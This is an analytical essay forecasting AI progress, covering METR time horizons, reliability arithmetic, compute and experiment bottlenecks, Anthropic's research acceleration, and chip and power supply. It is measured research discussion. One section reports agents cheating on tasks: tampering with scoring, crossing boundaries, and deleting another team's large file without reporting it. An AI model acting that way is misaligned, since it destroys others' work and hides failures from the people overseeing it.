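METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains why even an accurate eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a day of anyone's job. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the comparison is with a freelancer or a new employee, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

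Kinniment and her colleagues added tasks that require judgement, and the models were weaker on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From 50 percent to 99 percent

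A 50 percent horizon has to be converted before anyone can compare it with a threshold of 94.5 or 99 percent. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple method in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. For a task of length t and a 50 percent horizon of T,

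*success rate = 0.5^(t / T)*

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One reason to expect this pattern is that longer tasks have more steps, and an agent that cannot recover from mistakes has to get every step right.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

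*t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)*

A 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success then implies horizons of about 8.7 hours at 80 percent and 23 minutes at 99 percent. If the $50 task in the example takes a person an hour, the agent would succeed 97.5 percent of the time. It could replace the worker if an error costs $1,000 but not if it costs $10,000.

To complete eight-hour tasks 99 percent of the time, an agent would need a 50 percent horizon of about 552 hours. Reaching that would take about 4.4 more doublings. At the November 2026 rate, they would take 16 months, until early 2028. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2024, they would take two and a half years.

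*AI 2027* projected 80 percent success by March 2027 on software tasks that take people years. Going from 8.7 hours to a single working year of 2,000 hours takes nearly eight doublings, or about 28 months at the current rate, which would be early 2029. Meeting the March 2027 date would require the doublings to speed up sharply, as its authors expected.

### Where the constant failure rate may be wrong

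Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted new analysis showing that a more flexible curve, the Weibull, fits METR's data better. It has a second parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls as a task goes on. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. For a given 50 percent horizon, this makes agents better at very long tasks than Ord had first thought, but worse at short ones. Short tasks are the ones that matter for high reliability:

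| Success rate | Task length with a constant rate | Task length with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 94.5% | 2.2 hours | 25 minutes |
| 98.55% | 34 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

These figures again start from a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent. With k at 0.6, reaching 99 percent on eight-hour tasks would take about 8.4 doublings, or 30 months instead of 16. Ord adds that METR's log-logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull and predicts a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer. He concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain", so any date for reaching one is a rough guess.

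METR's measurements at 80 percent fall between the two columns. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of about a quarter. The constant rate would give about a third, and a k of 0.6 would give 15 percent. If the measured ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent has a horizon of nearly seven hours at 80 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50 percent horizon, since the 80 percent horizon has.

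Even the finding that the failure rate falls during a task may be mistaken. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. An agent fails quickly on hard tasks, so most of its successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. The average failure rate therefore seems to fall with length even if it is constant within every task. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises during a task, although this depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

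A firm that repeats one kind of task should therefore test the agent on its own work instead of taking the success rate from the average curve. An agent that succeeds 94.5 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 53 tasks in a row, so 53 straight successes would rule out a rate that low or lower at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 98.55 percent or lower at the same confidence takes 206 straight successes.

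Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between tests and daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. It finds that, at 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

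Naam's ratios overstate the problem to some extent. He estimated the METR figures from a general index of AI capability, and some of the tasks staff gave the models may have been impossible for anyone. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it is even roughly right, agents are a year and a half further from replacing workers at ordinary tasks than the test results imply.

### Tests on whole pieces of work

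The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closest to testing whether an agent could replace a freelancer. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and an agent passes a project if a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent at the time passed 2.5 percent of them. That result is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but client acceptance is the right standard for the threshold calculation, because a client who rejects the work has to pay someone else to do it.

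Epoch AI set a similar standard using its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which reports the November round, again found that no model met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

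A score of 65 percent here means that the average piece of work met about two thirds of the requirements, not that 65 percent of the work was usable. A research article that misses the main finding may need rewriting however well it meets the other requirements. The test is small and covers one organisation, but it is better evidence about replacing researchers and designers than a coding benchmark, where scores may not measure what a job requires.

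Rabanser, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability and the severity of failures. For example, they checked whether an agent that could handle "cancel my subscription" could also handle "end my plan". Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

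The metric for consistent outcomes subtracts 1 from twice an agent's success rate on each task and squares the result. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.64, whereas one that always completes nine tasks and always fails the tenth scores 1. Both succeed 90 percent of the time, but a firm can give the second agent's tenth task to a person once it knows which one it is, while the first agent needs a reviewer for everything. The finding means that users are not much better at knowing when to expect failures, even though agents now fail less often.

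### Agents that hide their failures

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

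GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The worst results were 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each instance of cheating cost the firm $1,000, cheating alone would add an average of $8 to the cost of each task at Astra's rate and $41 at Fable's, which would use up most of the $45 that the firm saved on wages. A firm cannot infer from twenty-five scenarios how often an agent would cheat on its own tasks, but the rates vary so much that the choice of model could determine whether an agent saves money. Cheating also weakens the case for human review, because a reviewer is more likely to miss a failure that looks like a success.

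### Nines and learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, argues that each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the last, so going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about as much as going from 90 to 99. A convincing demonstration may need only the first nine, which would explain why self-driving cars looked nearly ready for so many years.

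Similarly, in Ord's original model, each extra nine requires a failure rate one tenth as high, or 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. That took nearly two years when the horizon doubled every seven months, but it takes one year at the November 2026 rate. So Karpathy can be right about the work each nine takes even if the wait for each one gets shorter, as long as the effort going into AI keeps growing. The number of nines needed depends on the job. A self-driving car needs many because an error can kill someone, whereas the agent in the example with $1,000 errors needs fewer than two.

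Dwarkesh Patel's objection is harder to answer with a trend line. He argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they learn from their mistakes and build up knowledge of the job, and that today's models don't do this. He compares using these models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play one note and leave, while the teacher writes longer instructions for the next. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were.

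Workers make fewer errors as they learn, which raises the success rate an agent needs to replace them. If a new employee gets 10 percent of tasks wrong, an experienced one gets 1 percent wrong, and each error costs $1,000, an agent needs 85.5 percent success to replace the new employee but 94.5 percent to replace the same person a year later. An agent that stays at 90 percent would therefore seem worth using in the first month but not by the twelfth. METR's comparison with people new to the task is biased in the agent's favour for the same reason.

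Agents improve mostly because developers replace the model. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. Few employees improve that fast, but a new model still lacks a firm's unwritten knowledge. Patel's objection is therefore strongest for jobs that depend on that knowledge and weakest for programming, where much of what an agent needs is in the code.

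### Checking the work and trying again

Ord's constant-rate formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an agent can check its work and try again. Under the formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour task 81 percent of the time. Suppose the agent divides the task into eight one-hour steps, tests each result perfectly and gets one more attempt at any step that fails. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the agent completes the task 99.5 percent of the time, with no improvement in the underlying model.

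Some evidence suggests that agents already benefit from this. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But the calculation assumes that tests are perfect and attempts are independent, and either assumption could be wrong. If half of the failures are ones the agent would repeat, the success rate on the eight-hour task is about 90 percent instead of 99.5.

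METR's data suggest that agents often fail the same task repeatedly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only with the mixed third. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if failures were independent.

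Agents can also be poor judges of their own work. Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Retrying therefore works well in programming, where software tests can catch many of the errors, but much less well for a research article. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if Ord is right that failure rates fall as a task goes on, each fresh agent would start again at the high initial rate, so splitting a task among several agents would lose some of the benefit.

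People fail at long tasks too. The contractors METR timed succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, though their success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. An employee who knows the job would do better, but 1 percent is probably too low an estimate of the error rate for a person working alone for several days. If the person's error rate is 10 percent, the success rate an agent needs falls to 85.5 percent when an error costs $1,000 and to 89.55 percent when it costs $10,000.

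### Speeding up workers without replacing them

An agent below the threshold can still make a worker faster, though the early evidence was discouraging. In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Checking and correcting the AI's code took up some of the time it saved.

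METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38 percent less to 9 percent more. By then, some programmers would not do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the study. AI probably helped most with these tasks, so the estimate may understate the time AI saves.

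A more recent pilot avoided that problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so the better model alone made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was small and tested one task with an easily measured result, so the figure does not apply to programming in general.

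A speed-up of that size would matter for a rapid-automation scenario even if no agent were reliable enough to work unsupervised. In *AI 2027*, AI is already speeding up research a year before it can replace the best programmers, and much of the help in that year comes from agents working under people who direct them and discard their bad work. Unreliability is a larger obstacle to the scenario's later steps, because programmers who check every result can work only as fast as they can read.

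## Estimating how far experiments and compute limit AI research

Researchers usually test an idea in AI by training a model with it and measuring the result, so a shortage of compute could hold back even AI systems that could do research without supervision.

*AI 2027* includes this limit in its scenario. In March 2027, OpenBrain has agents equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but they only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress. By September, it runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any person, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, but OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because the company is short of compute for experiments. A critic therefore has to argue that this shortage would slow research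 more than the scenario assumes.

### How a shortage of compute caps progress

The elasticity formula for a partly automated economy also works for a laboratory, with research labour and compute as the two inputs. If they have equal weight and compute stays fixed,

*speed-up = ((L^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1) / 2)^(σ/(σ − 1))*

L is the factor by which research labour has grown, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When σ is below 1, the term containing L shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

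| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying labour by a million speeds up research barely more than multiplying it by ten. At 1 or above, the speed-up has no ceiling, though at exactly 1 it is only the square root of the increase in labour. If OpenBrain had started with 1,000 human researchers (an invented figure), 15 million would be a 15,000-fold increase, and a 50-fold speed-up would imply an elasticity of about 0.93.

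The difference greatly affects the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* puts the speed-up at 4 times in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If it rose steadily between those dates and then stayed at 50 until December, OpenBrain would make about 20 years of ordinary algorithmic progress in nine months. The same progress would take about 17 months if the speed-up were capped at 16, and ten years if it were capped at 2.

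These ceilings also assume equal weights, meaning that 1 percent more labour would initially help as much as 1 percent more compute. A company with plenty of chips and few good researchers would gain more from extra labour. If compute had a weight of a quarter, the ceiling would be 4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 256 at 0.8. Anyone who quotes a ceiling should therefore say how scarce they think researchers are now.

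### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity from data on leading AI developers. They looked at how the mix of compute and researchers changes with their prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages and companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes.

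In the baseline model, researchers and compute are substitutes, so AI could keep improving itself without compute holding it back. The second model accounts for frontier experiments growing larger, and it gives an elasticity of substitution of about zero. At zero, the ceiling on the speedup from extra researchers is 1, so they would add nothing without extra compute.

The two models can give such different results because they measure compute differently. Suppose a company has ten times as much research compute as it had three years ago, but its largest AI models also take ten times as much compute to train. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of the old size, they can run ten times as many. If they have to test ideas on models close to the largest size, they can run no more than before.

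Whitfill and Wu say their data on research compute and wages are limited, and they hope to run randomised trials. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill write that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For example, a company could give randomly chosen research teams more compute or more AI help and compare their discoveries with those of other teams.

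Until someone does this, a model of an intelligence explosion can be no more reliable than its assumption about experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people, but states that it does not cover the conditions under which a shortage of experimental compute could stop the process.

### Learning more from each experiment

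Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, treats the compute shortage as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Davidson replies that researchers can ease the constraint by choosing better experiments and running them at a smaller scale.

Suppose one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. If better researchers could raise that to one in five, the same chips would produce four times as many improvements. In the formula, this has the same effect as quadrupling compute, so the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 8. But choosing better experiments could increase the number of improvements at most 20-fold, because at that point every experiment would lead to one.

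Smaller experiments could help more. If each test uses a model that takes a hundredth of the compute, a company could run a hundred tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. This works only if results from the small models also hold for the large one. Davidson's reply and Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model therefore differ on how often improvements found on small models also work at full size, which researchers could measure.

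Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that compute and training time would slow progress, but point out that more efficient algorithms speed up experiments and training runs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A company loses this benefit if it uses the saved compute to build larger models and then has to test its ideas on those.

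Training time is a separate limit from the number of chips. In September 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so it would make more than eight years of progress while waiting for a two-month training run to finish. OpenBrain avoids this wait because in June it stopped launching giant training runs and began training its existing model almost continuously. This approach assumes that the most important discoveries can be added to an existing model.

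### The acceleration at Anthropic

Until late 2026, the debate had almost no direct evidence from inside a leading AI company. In July, METR (2026) listed several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. It did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of its model was how much a more capable AI would speed up algorithmic progress.

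METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, trying to measure the acceleration, and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main measure they published was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

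According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

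Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The published figures also cover only well-specified tasks, on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have increasingly mastered. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on internal models that the public cannot use.

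In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. AI progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration. At an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, the speed-up is the square root of the increase in labour, so this requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which leads Cotra to a rough figure of ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

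By this reasoning, the company is slightly ahead of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain does not triple its pace of algorithmic progress until January 2027. The same reasoning would rule out the most pessimistic row of the table, because at an elasticity of 0.5, with fixed compute and equal weights, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.8 would still be possible, but tripling the pace would then take 14 times the labour.

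### Whether Anthropic also added compute for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute grew at its usual rate, but Anthropic may have increased it faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute is a separate budget.

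Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent reduces AI's direct share of the acceleration to 44 percent. Growth in compute also reduces how much more productive researchers need to be. If compute and labour both tripled, algorithms would improve three times as fast with three times the labour instead of nine.

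Other estimates of researchers' productivity don't settle which is right. Anthropic stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a fourfold speed-up from an earlier model very unlikely. "Fourfold" here means that AI helped as much as giving every employee four hours for each hour they worked, including time in meetings.

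Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, and METR's published findings don't show how much Anthropic added. Chips are scarce, and a company that moves them to experiments has fewer left for training and customers. If Anthropic could not expand experiments in proportion to labour, more of the credit belongs to AI.

His argument still affects how we should interpret METR's most worrying finding. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. AI labour may be able to replace experiments, or Anthropic may be able to run more experiments by moving chips from other uses, which it could do only for a while. In the June of *AI 2027*, experiments take a quarter of OpenBrain's compute, so the company could at most quadruple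 them by giving them all of it. After that, experiments could grow only as fast as the company acquired new chips or reduced the compute each experiment needs.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Davidson's reply depends on AI that can choose good experiments, and a study in July 2026 suggested that this was still a weakness. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each question. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

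The method avoids two problems with earlier tests. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most benchmarks use narrow tasks with easily verified results, whereas much of research consists of deciding what would count as an answer. Other evaluators had submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where overworked reviewers often judge badly. Researchers who have written an unpublished paper on a question know it well, and an agent cannot find their answer online. But these researchers might prefer their own approach, and two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

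A more direct test of invention would compare the gain from a new training method developed by agents with the gain from a recent human one. The agents would have to be models trained before the human method became public, since a newer model might reproduce it from its training data.

More agents like the ones that Kirgis and colleagues tested would do little to relieve a compute shortage. An agent that spends thousands of dollars on unpromising experiments uses up chips that a better researcher could have used. These agents lack what is often called research taste, the ability to decide what to study and which experiments to run. In *AI 2027*, the January 2027 model has the research taste of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile, and people still do much of the choosing until the summer.

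The agents' failures are compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic and are only weak evidence against a doubling of progress. If people choose the questions and agents write the code, a team can test its ideas much sooner, even though the agents have few good ideas of their own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Together with this finding, the agents' failures are much stronger evidence that the scenario's second step, the automation of research itself, had not happened by the autumn of 2026.

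The remaining human work may become easier to track. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show whether AI is improving at the hardest tasks or only at those it had already nearly automated. The average rating could be misleading, since a team whose AI scored 5 on fifty tasks and 0 on ten would still have to wait for people to do the ten.

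### Experiments outside the computer

Experiments limit laboratory scientists even more than they limit AI researchers. An AI company can buy more chips and run the same program on all of them, but a biologist has to grow cells, maintain instruments and wait. If AI makes it easier to think of hypotheses but not to test them, testing becomes the bottleneck and untested hypotheses pile up.

Suppose researchers at a laboratory think of ten good hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, they still test eight, and their backlog grows by twelve a month instead of two. They learn more only if AI helps them choose better hypotheses or test them faster.

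*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a formula that is more favourable to rapid progress. It combines thinking with physical labour and equipment:

*research effort = (thinking)^0.7 × (physical labour and equipment)^0.3*

The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour makes up about 70 percent of spending on research and development. With the same laboratories, a thousand times as much thinking would raise research effort 126-fold. That estimate is probably too high, because some of those wages pay people to handle samples and run machines, and the paper notes that thinking and human labour differ. If half of the 70 percent pays for physical work, the exponent on thinking falls to 0.35 and the gain to 11-fold. The formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other inputs is 1. If it were 0.5, with the original weights, even unlimited thinking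 would raise research effort only 3.3-fold. Robots could relax the limit by doing the physical work once they are built.

Drug trials add a wait that neither robots nor money can remove. If a trial has to show that patients survive for five years, it takes at least five years. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, an AI that discovered it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. Even *AI 2027*, which has superintelligence running much of the economy in 2028, describes the American regulator's approval of new medicines as "excruciatingly slow", despite record speed.

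Choosing better drug candidates could increase the number of new drugs even if each one took as long to test. If one candidate in ten passes its trials today and AI raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. Regulators might also accept early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. These changes could make medicine progress several times faster within a decade or two, but they would not shorten a decade of trials to a few months.

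Mathematics has almost none of these delays. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so an AI can try thousands of arguments and discard the failures without training a model, buying a reagent or recruiting a patient. The AI still needs compute to generate the arguments, and people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. But testing an idea takes little effort compared with finding it, so more or better AI labour produces results much more directly.

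Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can reason, but poor evidence about how soon it will cure diseases. AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. Making a training program run faster is a little like mathematics, because a computer can measure the result within minutes or hours. Testing whether a new training method still works in the largest models is more like a drug trial. The speed of the scenario's third step depends on how much of the remaining research requires tests like these.

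## Checking whether chips, power and data centres can keep pace

A company that wants to test ideas on large models needs many chips at once, and it can't put them to use faster than factories make them and power companies connect them. Readers can check a scenario against these limits by converting the compute it assumes for each year into chips, electricity and money, and comparing the result with what suppliers can deliver.

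Dean (2025) has already done the conversion for *AI 2027* in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. In the forecast, the world's stock grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. That rate comes from multiplying a factor of 1.35 for better chips by a factor of 1.65 for higher production. The leading company's share of the total also rises, so its compute grows 3.4 times a year.

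Epoch AI has since published figures to compare with these. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch AI's January 2026 count of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives figures for OpenAI. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

| Measure | *AI 2027* and its supplement | Later figure |
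|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | Over 15 million |
| Power needed to run them | 15 GW | Over 10 GW |
| Leading company's power, 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW at OpenAI |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | About 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW in OpenAI's internal forecast |

The world's stock of AI compute was a little behind the forecast, while OpenAI was about level with the fictional OpenBrain. Going from 15 million to 100 million by the end of 2027 requires growth of about 2.6 times a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would bring the total to 100 million in August 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that builds on Dean's, puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year, which would push that date to June 2028. If chips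 were the only limit, the scenario's compute would arrive within about six months of its assumed date.

These counts are rough because chip makers often don't disclose exact sales. Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue to 2030 estimated that Microsoft had between 150,000 and 600,000 H100-equivalents at the start of that year. The study concluded that training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Epoch AI's newer figures suggest that leading developers' compute is still growing about that fast in 2026. Their power capacity is growing only 2.5 to 3 times a year, and more efficient chips account for the rest of the growth in compute.

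### From the chip factory to the grid

A chip factory takes several years to build and equip, but AI companies can take over production lines that now serve other customers. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3 percent of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, in 2023. Even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 percent by 2027. After that, much less capacity is left to take over, and Dean expected growth in chip production to slow from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in total AI compute will fall to a factor of 1.25 a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

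The tighter limits before 2027 are packaging and memory. Advanced packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly enough for AI work. TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, and the company planned to expand it by a factor of 1.6 a year through 2026. Dean assumed that packaging and memory lines could each double every year, but that newer designs would be harder to make, reducing effective growth to a factor of 1.65 a year.

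The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has since developed and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. That covers the whole period in which research accelerates in the *AI 2027* scenario.

*The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's findings, lists lead times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Amodei told Patel that companies have to commit to a data centre a year or two ahead. The wait for a grid connection varies by location, and in the United States it is so long that many developers plan to generate their own power.

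These waits overlap, so the longest one determines when a data centre can open. Suppose a company orders everything in January 2027 for a data centre with its own gas power station. On the longer estimates, the building and the memory are ready by January 2029 and the transformers by January 2030, but the turbines don't arrive until 2032. Buying more chips would not bring the opening forward. If the company can connect to the grid instead, it could open two years earlier.

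Most of the equipment a laboratory will use in 2027 was on order by the end of 2026, so a shortage that starts now would mainly affect 2028 and later.

### What the electricity projection allows

In its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, which is growth of about 16 percent a year. The agency also warned that AI's expansion is straining electricity grids and disrupting equipment supply chains (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), so it estimates demand under present policies, not the physical maximum.

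Electricity growing at 16 percent a year seems hard to reconcile with compute that doubles or triples. Two things narrow the gap, because AI can take a larger share of the electricity and chips can do more with each unit of it:

*growth in AI compute = growth in data-centre electricity × growth in AI's share × growth in chip efficiency*

The IEA's earlier 2026 report projected that electricity use by AI-focused data centres would triple between 2025 and 2030, while total data-centre use would double to 950 TWh. The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* reports that the efficiency of AI chips has doubled every two and a half to three years, or 3.2 to 4 times over five years. If that rate continues, three times the electricity would support about 10 to 12 times as much AI compute in 2030 as in 2025.

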